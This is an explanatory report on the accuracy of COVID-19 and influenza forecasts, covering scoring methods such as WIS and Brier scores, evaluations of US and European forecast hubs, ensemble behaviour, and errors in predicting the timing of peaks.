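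The peak in deaths is also easier to predict than the peak in infections, because a forecaster who knows that infections have peaked can predict it without predicting any change in behaviour. But forecasters can't learn this early enough from deaths alone. *Data-driven modeling reveals a universal dynamic underlying the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) fitted a curve to deaths recorded up to 15, 13, 10 and 5 days before they peaked. During exponential growth, the fit gave almost no information about the date of the peak, and forecasts became reliable only a few days before the peak.

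### Limits that better data cannot remove

Pei and colleagues measured how fast errors grow in the influenza model. They simulated 1,000 outbreaks and added random errors of about 10% to the susceptible and infected shares at various times, from ten weeks before the peak to six weeks after it. Errors introduced before the peak grew exponentially during the early phase of the outbreak, while those introduced afterwards generally stayed stable. Within a week, the spread of the forecasts typically exceeded about 18% of their average. They assumed that the model was correct, so errors in real forecasts would be larger.

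The same study compared these errors with the effect of chance, such as whether one person happens to infect three others or none. Chance also spread the forecasts out, but more slowly. Better surveillance can reduce the errors but not the effect of chance. In *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*, an epidemic whose *R*₀ and starting state are known exactly can still take many different courses because infection is random. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes simulations by Holme and Takaguchi in which predictability declined rapidly with time even though the state of every individual was known at the start.

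*On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (2017) reports more optimistic results. It measured the regularity of historical records for nine diseases, including influenza and measles, without using a transmission model. Its measure, permutation entropy, is based on how often neighbouring values occur in each possible order. Three successive weekly counts can occur in six orders, such as lowest, middle, highest. When all six are equally common, the order of past counts does not help predict the next one; the series is more predictable when a few dominate. For most diseases, predictability disappeared only when the records were much longer than a single outbreak.

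*EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, cites a more specific result, that predictability drops significantly when the stretch of data analysed is longer than 10 to 16 weeks. This range is not how far ahead anyone can forecast, so the result does not mean that a peak is predictable ten weeks in advance. A series can also be regular overall and still have an unpredictable turn, because most of its weeks are not turning points.

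## How accurate death forecasts are one to four weeks ahead

The best forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths were clearly more accurate than assuming no change, even four weeks ahead, but about a third of the models in the main US evaluation were not. The US hub stopped accepting death forecasts in March 2023, and the latest forecasts in the studies below are from around the winter of 2022–23.

### Scoring one forecast

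Teams gave the hubs a range of possible outcomes as well as a central estimate. The weighted interval score (WIS) judges both. It begins with a score for each prediction interval. If the interval runs from *l* to *u* and should miss the outcome with probability α (0.5 for a 50% interval, 0.05 for a 95% interval), then:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome from the interval

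The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For a forecast with *K* intervals and a median of *m*, and an outcome of *y*, the full score is:

WIS = [|*y* − *m*| + sum over the intervals of α × interval score] ÷ (2*K* + 1)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 500 deaths, a 50% interval from 450 to 560 and a 95% interval from 350 to 700. If 600 people die, the outcome is 40 deaths above the top of the 50% interval but inside the 95% interval.

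| Part of the forecast | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 600 − 500 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 0.5 × (110 + 4 × 40) | 135 |
| 95% interval | 0.05 × (350 + 0) | 17.5 |

The results add up to 252.5, and dividing by 5 gives a WIS of 50.5 deaths. Lower scores are better. For a forecast without a range, the WIS equals the absolute error, so a prediction of 500 with no range would have scored 100.

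The next table compares this forecast with a narrower one that has the same median, a 50% interval from 480 to 520 and a 95% interval from 440 to 560.

| Actual deaths | WIS of wider forecast | WIS of narrower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 510 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| 600 | 50.5 | 73.2 |
| 760 | 170.5 | 233.2 |

The narrower forecast scores better only if the median is nearly right. Statisticians call the weighted interval score (WIS) a proper score because forecasters do best on average by reporting their true uncertainty.

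The WIS measures error in number of deaths, so the largest outbreaks dominate an average over many places. Predicting 1,000 deaths when 1,100 people die counts as the same error as predicting 100 when 200 die, although deaths in the second case were twice the forecast. Bosse (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, proposes taking natural logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring them. The two errors then become 0.10 and 0.69. Applying this method to data from the European hub changed the ranking of the forecasters.

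### Coverage and the baseline

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. A forecaster whose 95% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes is overconfident. Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful, because anyone can achieve it with very wide intervals.

A WIS of 50 may be excellent in a state where thousands are dying each week and poor in one with a steady 100 deaths a week, so forecasters need something to compare it with. The US hub used a baseline model whose median forecast was no change from the latest weekly count, with intervals based on the size of past week-to-week changes. A model's relative WIS is its average score divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Teams did not all forecast the same weeks and states, and some weeks and states were harder to predict than others. Cramer, Ray and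 colleagues adjusted the relative scores for this in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022).

### The US record

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, including the baseline and the hub's ensemble. The forecasts covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and 55 locations: the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the whole country. A model qualified if it had complete forecasts for at least 47 of the weeks. The table shows some results for the 50 states, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

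| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The ensemble's score was 39% better than the baseline's, and two individual models scored nearly as well as the ensemble. Eighteen models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals missed 10% of outcomes instead of the expected 5%.

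The table also shows that coverage and WIS can disagree. The baseline's intervals covered almost as many outcomes as the ensemble's, but its forecasts were much less accurate. USC-SI_kJalpha beat the baseline by 25%, but its 95% intervals missed nearly half of the outcomes, so a hospital that treated their upper end as a worst case would often have had too few beds.

Forecasts became less accurate further ahead. Among teams that forecast all 50 states, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. But the baseline deteriorated faster than the best models did:

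| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Lowest average WIS of any model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

The best error score was 30% lower than the baseline's at one week and 43% lower at four. The gain is larger at four weeks, even though the models' own forecasts are less accurate then, because deaths have had more time to move away from the latest count. Only two teams forecast every state 20 weeks ahead, and their error scores at that distance were 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week.

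Accuracy also varied by place. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, but its relative WIS ranged from 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana to 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Where few people die each week, much of the week-to-week change is due to chance, which no model can predict.

The task was easier than forecasting from death certificates would be, for two reasons. Forecasts were due on Mondays and the first target week ended that Saturday, so "one week ahead" meant a week that had already begun. The hub also scored deaths by date of report, using running totals from Johns Hopkins University, so the scores do not include the error that nowcasting adds to forecasts by week of death.

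### A harder benchmark

Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, judged some of the same US teams less favourably. They examined national death forecasts from eight teams that had submitted every week from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021. None of the teams beat a simple benchmark one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks.

The benchmark was a quadratic curve fitted to the latest five values of the cumulative total, which means that predicted weekly deaths rise or fall by the same number each week. While a trend lasts, this is harder to beat than the no-change baseline. The table shows average errors in the predicted national total, in deaths.

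| Weeks ahead | Benchmark, June–October 2020 | Hub ensemble, June–October 2020 | Benchmark, November 2020–March 2021 | Hub ensemble, November 2020–March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 654 | 945 | 2,415 | 4,943 |
| 2 | 1,830 | 1,168 | 5,515 | 6,274 |
| 3 | 3,848 | 1,535 | 9,896 | 7,518 |
| 4 | 6,541 | 1,899 | 15,132 | 9,422 |

In the first period, the benchmark's error grew tenfold from one-week to four-week forecasts, while the ensemble's doubled. The benchmark's error grew so much because it extends a rise past the peak. In the made-up wave from the start of this report, with data up to week 5, the benchmark would overestimate total deaths by 58 in week 6 and by 976 in week 9. Repeating the latest weekly count would give errors of 60 and 160 for the same weeks.

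The ensemble's advantage at three and four weeks was statistically significant in the first period but not in the second, when its errors were much larger. Each period had only 20 forecasts, which makes a real difference hard to detect. Most teams predicted too few deaths. When Coroneo and colleagues penalised underprediction more heavily than overprediction, the teams' advantage was almost never significant.

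The benchmark may also have had an unfair advantage. The US hub had told teams it would score them against the Johns Hopkins totals, but Coroneo and colleagues scored them against totals from CDC's website. If CDC's total was a few thousand higher, every team would appear to underpredict by that amount, even one week ahead, while the benchmark would not because it was fitted to CDC's totals. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the teams' one-week forecasts of weekly deaths than it first appears.

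### A different measure

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) found in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* that most US models did worse than the no-change baseline. They compared 22 individual models, including the baseline, on 1,572 four-week forecasts of state deaths in 2021. Every model had made all of these forecasts, so the comparison needed no adjustment for difficulty.

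Colonna and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing actual deaths by predicted deaths and taking the geometric mean of these ratios. On this measure, the baseline beat 17 models. But errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model predicts 100 deaths when 125 people die, and later predicts 125 when 100 die, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.8, and their geometric mean is 1, the same as for a perfect forecast. A no-change forecast like the baseline tends to be too low as a wave rises and too high as it falls, so it can do well on this measure while being wrong nearly every week. They also measured the spread of the ratios separately, and the baseline did relatively poorly on that.

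The baseline also had the third-best score for its ranges. This score depended mainly on a statistical test of whether outcomes fell in each part of the predicted range as often as forecast. Only six of the 22 models typically passed at the 5% level. The test treats each week's result as independent, but four-week forecasts made in successive weeks often miss in the same direction, so the test may have rejected some reasonable models.

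The two US evaluations disagree less than their main results suggest. A model can score well on the WIS by getting close to the number of deaths, even if its ranges are too narrow, while the test used by Colonna and colleagues penalises such ranges heavily. Both evaluations found that overconfidence was common and that the hub's ensemble did well.

### Forecasts for 81 countries

Researchers at Imperial College London began publishing weekly death forecasts in March 2020. *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, by Bhatia, Parag and colleagues, assessed the forecasts made for 81 countries up to 29 November 2020. The forecasts came from an ensemble that averaged three simple transmission models, which estimated the reproduction number mainly from deaths.

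One week ahead, 89.4% of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The simulated deaths differed from the actual number by 40% on average (a mean relative error of 0.4). The forecasts were more accurate than a no-change model in about three-quarters of the weeks when an epidemic was clearly growing or shrinking, but less accurate in about three-quarters of the weeks when the direction was unclear. The same forecasting method will therefore look worse in a study that covers many quiet weeks than in a study of large waves.

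The mean relative error four weeks ahead was 2.6, but a few very large errors can produce an average like this. For example, 99 errors of 0.4 and one of 220 would average 2.6. The error was smaller than the actual number of deaths in 66% of four-week forecasts and 91% of one-week forecasts. Bhatia and colleagues considered errors beyond four weeks unacceptably high.

### Europe

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered ten weeks from October to December 2020. The ensemble had good coverage but did not clearly beat the single models. The second part of the project, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), gave stronger results for deaths from January to April 2021. It used three simple benchmarks. One repeated the latest count, one extended the latest growth rate if deaths had been steadily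 rising or falling, and one used exponential smoothing, a standard time-series method. The table shows the average WIS of the ensemble and the first two benchmarks.

| Forecast | Ensemble | Latest count repeated | Latest growth extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, one week ahead | 150 | 277 | 269 |
| Germany, two weeks ahead | 225 | 525 | 490 |
| Poland, one week ahead | 103 | 167 | 190 |
| Poland, two weeks ahead | 137 | 275 | 284 |

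Here the ensemble easily beat a trend benchmark even at one week, unlike in the US comparison. One likely reason is that this benchmark estimated its growth rate from only two counts, which makes it more sensitive to chance than a curve fitted to five. The period was also relatively easy to forecast because restrictions in both countries were fairly stable. All the outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals, but there were only 12 forecasts of each kind, and perfectly calibrated intervals would contain all 12 outcomes about half the time.

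*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest European evaluation, covering 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The European hub's ensemble had a better relative weighted interval score (WIS) than 91% of the competing death forecasts. Its performance relative to the other models was about the same at four weeks as at one. For cases, its performance declined at longer horizons, so Sherratt and colleagues advised readers to give more weight to death forecasts than to case forecasts beyond two weeks.

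There is little evidence from after March 2022. *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries* compared a new model with the European ensemble in Italy, Czechia and France. The two gave similar central forecasts of deaths on most dates. The new model did worst in France, where it failed to capture the drop in deaths after the outbreak of December 2022.

### How ensembles work

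A hub builds an ensemble one quantile at a time. For a given state and week, it combines every team's median, then does the same for each end of each interval. The US hub averaged the values until July 2020 and then used their median.

The choice between mean and median matters when one forecast is badly wrong. Suppose five models put the upper end of the 95% interval at 600, 620, 650, 700 and 5,000 deaths. The mean is 1,514, while the median is 650. A few highly anomalous forecasts made the European hub's ranges extremely wide, and it also switched to the median, in July 2021. Sherratt and colleagues found that this choice affected accuracy more than any method of weighting the models.

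Giving more weight to models with good past scores often does little to improve forecasts. In the German and Polish study, weighting by recent scores slightly improved the death forecasts for Germany and slightly worsened those for Poland. The weights fluctuated a lot because models that had done well recently did not reliably do well next. Colonna and colleagues had more success with weights based on their own measure. Their test rejected the hub's ensemble in 12 of 49 states and their weighted ensemble in none.

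Ensembles are steady because the models' errors partly cancel out. If each model has a typical error of 20% and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, the typical error of an average of *n* models is:

20% × √(0.5 + 0.5/*n*)

The ensemble's error is 15.0% with eight models and 14.3% with 40. Adding more models cannot bring it below 14.1%, because errors that all the models share do not cancel. For example, if every team assumes that people will keep their current habits and people change them, the ensemble will be wrong.

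The US results fit this pattern. Coroneo and colleagues built an ensemble from only the eight teams in their study, and its average error was larger than the full ensemble's at every horizon. Cramer and colleagues found that the hub's ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts. It rarely made the single best forecast, and did so less often than any other model, but nobody could have known in advance which team would beat it.

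### Why averaging flattens the peak

The same averaging creates a problem around a peak. Suppose two models both predict a peak of 700 deaths, but two weeks apart.

| Weeks ahead | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 480 | 530 |
| 2 | 700 | 540 | 620 |
| 3 | 560 | 620 | 590 |
| 4 | 400 | 700 | 550 |
| 5 | 280 | 600 | 440 |

The average peaks at 620, lower than either model's peak. It is also flatter, staying between 530 and 620 for four weeks. With two models the median equals the mean, so using the median would not help.

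The average can still be the safer forecast. If either model turns out to be exactly right, the average will be off by 94 deaths a week, while a forecaster who picks one of the models will be off by either zero or 188. For weekly deaths, avoiding the larger error is worth losing the chance of a perfect forecast. But the average is a poor way to predict the height of the peak. Averaging the highest weekly count from each model would be better, and here that gives 700.

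Averaging the models' ranges can mislead in a similar way. If one model's 95% interval is 400 to 500 deaths and another's is 600 to 700, averaging the ends gives 500 to 600, a range that is unlikely under both models. A hub can avoid this by pooling the models' probabilities instead, which gives a range of roughly 400 to 700. But the pooled ranges can be too wide when the models mostly agree. Colonna and colleagues tested an equally weighted ensemble of this kind and rejected it in almost three-quarters of the states.

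### Forecasts by people

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) tested whether people looking at charts can forecast as well as models, which take time to build. They showed researchers and volunteers past cases and deaths on a website and asked them to enter a median and a range for each of the next four weeks. They then averaged the answers and compared them with an ensemble of the other models submitted to the German and Polish hub.

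Two weeks ahead, the crowd's WIS was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases but 26% worse for deaths. One possible reason is that a model can calculate expected deaths from recent cases, while a person has to judge the delay between the two by eye. Cases depend more on changes in behaviour and policy, which people may notice before a model can account for them.

Only thirty-two people took part in the crowd forecast. Most dropped out after one submission, and a typical forecast combined the answers of six. The only two who took part every week were study authors. The comparison for deaths also covered less than three months, starting in mid-December 2020. Over a longer period, the German and Polish study found that the crowd clearly beat the ensemble on deaths in one case, the four-week-ahead forecasts for Poland.

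*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* repeated the experiment from May to August 2021. This time the crowd performed about as well as the European hub's ensemble on both cases and deaths, although the result depended on details of the scoring. Some participants predicted the reproduction number instead, and a model converted their answers into cases and deaths. For deaths, this worked less well than asking for death forecasts directly.

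A crowd's forecasts can be useful even when they are less accurate than the models' forecasts. Bosse found that adding another forecast to the German and Polish ensemble generally improved it, even if the added forecast alone was worse than the ensemble.

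## How well forecasts have predicted the peak itself

COVID-19 models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many once they were falling. Six weeks before the peak, the predicted peak date was typically wrong by about three weeks. There is less evidence on peak dates than on weekly counts, and most of it comes from 2020.

### Too low on the way up, too high on the way down

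Cramer and colleagues looked separately at four periods when US deaths changed quickly. These were summer 2020 in the South and Southwest, late autumn 2020 in the upper Midwest, spring 2021 in Michigan, where the Alpha variant was spreading, and the Delta wave of summer 2021. The models generally predicted too few deaths during the rise and too many during the fall, and these errors were worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The researchers saw similar errors when they examined more waves.

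Any forecast that reacts late will predict too few deaths before the peak and too many after it. In the made-up wave that peaks at 590 deaths in week 7, carrying the latest count forward by two weeks predicts 290 deaths for week 5, when 510 people die, and 590 for week 9, when 480 die. Averaging several models can make these errors worse by flattening the predicted peak.

The US hub's ensemble made the same errors. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes over the whole 79 weeks, but fewer than 80% in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but the central forecasts were still too low at first and too high later, and the intervals were so wide that a hospital could have learned little from them about when deaths would peak.

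The ensemble's worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for the week ending 5 December 2020, during the winter rise. Fifteen of the 26 other models did better that week, although the ensemble was the most accurate model over the whole period. Its worst one-week-ahead forecasts were for the week ending 16 January 2021, when nine of the 26 did better.

Case forecasts were even less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues) sorted weeks into rises, peaks, falls and troughs by the estimated reproduction number. Accuracy was generally worst during rises and next worst during falls. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The ensemble often predicted a probable or possible rise or fall in cases, but not how fast they would change. After repeated failures of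 this kind, CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

Death forecasts were generally more reliable than case forecasts. Lopez and colleagues point out that death models could use recent cases as an input, while case models had no equally clear early signal. Despite this advantage, death forecasts for the state waves still had errors in direction.

### How far off the predicted dates were

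Few researchers have measured errors in the date of the peak in deaths. For *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models and found only seven that covered at least five countries and had dated archives of past forecasts. The researchers belonged to IHME's forecasting team, which built one of the seven, but they published their data and code.

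They defined the peak using daily deaths, not weekly ones. Because daily counts jump around, they smoothed them with LOESS, which fits a curve to the days around each date and gives the nearest days the most weight. They then dated the peaks on the smoothed curve. A country or US state could have more than one peak. They compared each peak with the forecasts that modellers had released at least seven days before it.

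The median error in the predicted date of the peak was 8 days when the peak was one week away, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight weeks. At six weeks, the median error ranged from 15 days for the University of Southern California's model to 34 days for one from the University of California, Los Angeles.

Models tended to predict the peak too early, by a median of 8 days for a place's first peak and 7 days for later ones. This fits the errors in the US state waves, since a model that predicts the decline too soon also predicts too few deaths at the end of the rise. Having data from an earlier wave improved accuracy only a little, from a median absolute error of 19 days for first peaks to 16 days for later ones.

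In an earlier preprint with the same title, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported larger errors, of 13 days at one week and 30 days at eight weeks. The published version added later peaks and used a slightly different set of models, so its smaller errors do not show that forecasting had improved. The preprint's eight-week errors ranged from 27 days for two of the models to 54 days for one from Los Alamos National Laboratory. One of the two best was IHME's original bell curve, which had underestimated total deaths, so a model can predict the date of the peak as well as other models do and still be badly wrong about what follows.

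These errors are hard to judge without a baseline. The table therefore compares the published medians with a rule that uses no data and predicts every day that deaths will peak exactly four weeks later.

| Time left until the peak | Median error of the models | Error of always saying "in four weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 days | 8 days | 15–21 days |
| 42–48 days | 20 days | 14–20 days |
| 56–62 days | 29 days | 28–34 days |

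Six and eight weeks before the peak, the models did about as well as the rule. They were clearly better one week before it, but by then someone who always said that deaths were peaking that day would have been wrong by only 7 to 13 days. The models had some skill, since no single rule does well at all three lead times, but the results are weak evidence that anyone could date a peak two months ahead.

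The rule also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers counted back from peaks that had already happened. In a place where deaths stayed flat all year, the rule would have predicted a peak every day, and their method would have missed all of those errors.

The models appeared to do much better at predicting total deaths. In the most recent forecasts that Friedman and colleagues could check at six weeks, the median error in the cumulative total was 8%. But that total includes deaths from before the forecast. If 100,000 people have already died and a model predicts 20,000 more deaths when 30,000 occur, its total is only 7.7% too low, but its number of new deaths is a third too low. A small error in the total therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the peak.

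### Ten waves in US states

*Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2023) tested four models on ten waves of deaths in US states, six in spring 2020 and four that summer. Of 33 CDC-listed models reviewed, only these four provided the past state-level forecasts of daily deaths that the test required.

They treated the true date of each peak as uncertain. They fitted many plausible smooth curves to a wave's daily deaths and measured each forecast's error against the whole range of possible peak dates from those curves. This reflects the uncertainty in noisy counts better than choosing one date, but even a perfect forecast has an error above zero.

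The most accurate model was Youyang Gu's, which combined a transmission model with machine learning. Its error was about 15 days or less when the peak was three to six weeks away. This accuracy is modest, since always predicting that the peak was 30 days away would have been wrong by at most 12 days over the same range. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gu's model because the researchers' measure adds some error for the uncertain peak date.

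A better sign of skill is that, on average, the model's forecasts reached the right peak date ten days ahead and stayed there. A date counted as right if it fell inside a window at least a week wide. Exceptionally good results in Arizona and Georgia account for much of the ten-day average. IHME's model often predicted the right date much earlier but then moved away from it, so someone following its forecasts at the time could not have known which date to believe.

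The height of the peak was also hard to predict. Errors were generally around 50% three to six weeks ahead and still averaged 20–25% as the peak approached.

As a simpler test, Dautel and colleagues also checked whether each forecast put the peak in the future or the past. They used forecasts from the 40 days before each peak and the two weeks after it.

| Model | Correct before the peak | Correct after the peak |
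|---|---|---|
| IHME | 81% | 79% |
| Youyang Gu | 66% | 90% |
| University of Texas | 52% | 91% |
| Los Alamos | 38% | 100% |

The Los Alamos model was right every time after the peak, but on most days before the peak it failed to show one still to come. Its scores were the closest to those of someone who always said that the peak had passed, which would be 0% before the peak and 100% after it.

These figures give a rough idea of how much to trust a forecast that deaths have peaked. Suppose a reader initially thinks deaths are as likely to have peaked as not, and that every wrong forecast made before a peak implied that it had passed. A Los Alamos forecast that deaths have peaked would then raise the probability that they have from 50% to only 62% (100/162). An IHME forecast would raise it to 81% (79/98), even though IHME's model was right less often after the peak.

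The percentages are averages over four to ten waves, and accuracy varied a lot from wave to wave. Three of the four models later stopped forecasting deaths, and the researchers had too few forecasts to test the models on the following winter. The results may not apply to outcomes other than deaths. When IHME's model forecast hospitalisations in 12 state waves, it was correct 86% of the time before the peak but only 49% after it, because it often predicted that the peak was still to come.

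### More recent winters

Newer results come from forecasts of hospital admissions and doctor's visits rather than deaths. They can show whether forecasters have become better at predicting turning points, but not how large the errors would be for deaths.

For the 2025–26 influenza season, CDC received forecasts of hospital admissions from 53 models and evaluated 39 of them. The FluSight ensemble ranked seventh and was one of only 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. But its 50% and 95% intervals both missed the rise in national admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January.

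Some of the January error may have come from the early data, which put the peak a week too late. Forecasts based on those data would have started from a wave that still seemed to be growing.

The German forecasts for 2024–25 also did well on average but poorly at the peak. Schienle reports that most of the models beat simple benchmarks and that their ranges were generally well calibrated. But many predicted a decline too early, some of them two or three weeks before hospitalisations peaked. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike ensembles in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

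The errors in Germany resemble those in the COVID-19 death forecasts of 2020, which also put the peak too early. Forecasters should therefore be wary when several models predict that a rising curve is about to peak, because the models may all rest on the assumption that growth will fade.

Shaman and colleagues predicted peak dates more successfully in their 2012–13 influenza forecasts for US cities. By the end of December, most of these forecasts were within a week of the actual peak. Influenza forecasters had data from many past winters, which COVID-19 modellers lacked in 2020. But these results cover only one season, and the forecasts used doctor's visits, which peak earlier than deaths.

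The dates of past peaks can also be a poor guide to the next one. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that national influenza admissions peaked around 5 December 2022, 30 December 2023 and 8 February 2025. Using the average of the first two dates to predict the third would have given a date more than seven weeks too early. Averaging all three would have put the 2025–26 peak in early January, about a week late. Because the error can change this much from one winter to the next, one season is too few to judge the rule.

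The 2024–25 season also had two peaks several weeks apart. A score based only on the highest week would have counted an exact prediction of the first peak's date as several weeks wrong. Friedman and colleagues avoided this by allowing several peaks in each place, but then had to decide which bumps in the curve were large enough to count as peaks.

### Why "same as last week" does well at a peak

Deaths change least from week to week near the peak of a wave, so a baseline that repeats the latest count is most accurate at that point. Forecasters also most want to beat the baseline there. The table shows the baseline's errors in the made-up wave.

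| Week | Actual deaths | Baseline forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 410 | 290 | 120 |
| 5 | 510 | 410 | 100 |
| 6 | 570 | 510 | 60 |
| 7 | 590 | 570 | 20 |
| 8 | 560 | 590 | 30 |
| 9 | 480 | 560 | 80 |

Suppose a model correctly predicts in week 7 that deaths will fall, but forecasts 520 deaths for week 8 when the actual number is 560. Its error of 40 deaths is larger than the baseline's, so it scores worse, even though the baseline did not predict the fall.

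This may partly explain why most of the case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated seemed to do better at peaks than during rises and falls. The researchers compared a model's score in each phase with the baseline's average score over all phases, not with the baseline's score in the same phase. A model could therefore look good at peaks simply because peaks are easy to score well on, and the comparison does not show whether it beat the baseline there.

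Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline also outscored many teams when cases were rising or falling fast, but only because its prediction ranges were wide. The teams' models often predicted some change, but their ranges were too narrow to include what happened.

The baseline is easier to beat with forecasts made further ahead. In the US evaluation of death forecasts, the ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts had a better average score than the baseline's in every week, but its one-week-ahead forecasts did not do so every week. Those averages cover all 50 states, which peaked at different times, so they do not measure accuracy at the peaks alone.

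The baseline can be nearly right by luck even four weeks ahead. In the made-up wave, it carries week 5's 510 deaths forward to week 9 and is off by only 30, because deaths rise and then fall back to about the same level. Scoring all the weeks in between would show that it missed the peak.

### The problem with scoring only the turns

Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only in the weeks when deaths turned can reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, including when none occur. Such scoring leaves out the false alarms these models raise in other weeks.

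This made-up example uses 100 weeks, drawn from many states, in which deaths have been rising. In ten of them, deaths fall the following week. Hospital admissions are already falling in 20 of the 100 weeks, including all ten that come before a fall in deaths. Each week, forecasters give the probability that deaths will fall the next week. They are scored by the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if deaths fall and 0 otherwise. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

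| Probability of a fall given by the forecaster | Score in the 10 weeks before a fall | Score in all 100 weeks | Score in the 20 weeks with falling admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every week | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% when admissions are falling, otherwise 0% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10% every week | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0% every week | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the ten weeks that were each followed by a fall, the forecaster who always predicts a fall gets a perfect score, although the forecasts contain no information. Over all 100 weeks, that forecaster comes last and the one who watches admissions comes first. But because falls are so rare, the average over all weeks barely separates the forecaster who knows that one week in ten brings a fall from the one who says that deaths will never fall.

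Studies of peak dates have a similar problem, because they include only waves that peaked. Some also leave out forecasts that fail completely. The University of Texas model predicted no peak in the four summer waves, so Dautel and colleagues could not calculate an error in days and left those waves out of the model's average error. Predicting a peak two months late would therefore have hurt the model's average more than predicting no peak.

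### Fairer ways to score a turn

An evaluator can instead choose the weeks using only what forecasters knew at the time. The last column of the table scores every week in which admissions were already falling, regardless of what happened to deaths next. The forecaster who honestly gives a 50% chance of a fall now scores best, rather than the one who always predicts a fall. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasters can estimate the phase of an epidemic in real time, so an evaluator could group weeks by that estimate instead of by the phase identified later. However, some of the selected weeks will be unrelated to a peak.

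Cramer and colleagues recommend judging models both on their overall average and at important moments. They think it is hard to design a single score that rewards both and still encourages forecasters to report their true uncertainty. Until such a score exists, evaluators can publish the two results side by side. The before-and-after percentages for the ten state waves are presented this way, so a model that always predicts that the peak has passed does badly on the "before" percentage.

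Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, scored forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 admissions on both the number of admissions and the direction of the trend. They scored direction using the ranked probability score, which treats the possible trends as ordered categories and penalises forecasts more the further they are from the observed trend.

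Suppose the categories are fall, steady and rise, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The probability of a fall is 0.1, and the probability of a fall or a steady trend is 0.4. The score compares these two running totals with what happened:

- If deaths rise, both totals should have been 0, and the score is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17.
- If deaths stay steady, they should have been 0 and 1, and the score is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37.
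- If deaths fall, both should have been 1, and the score is 0.9² + 0.6² = 1.17.

A forecaster who always predicts a fall with certainty scores 0 when deaths fall but 2 when they rise, so false predictions of a fall carry a heavy penalty as long as the evaluator counts every week. The baseline also loses its advantage at a peak, because a forecast close to the right number no longer earns credit if it gets the direction wrong. The results still depend on how large a drop the evaluator counts as a fall rather than a steady trend.

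Hospitals may care more about how much warning they get. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model*, a study of children's hospitals in Chile, counted the days between the point when predictions stabilised and the actual peak. This measure is easy for a hospital manager to understand, but nobody can be sure during the season that a prediction has stabilised for good, as IHME's early peak dates for the 2020 state waves illustrate.

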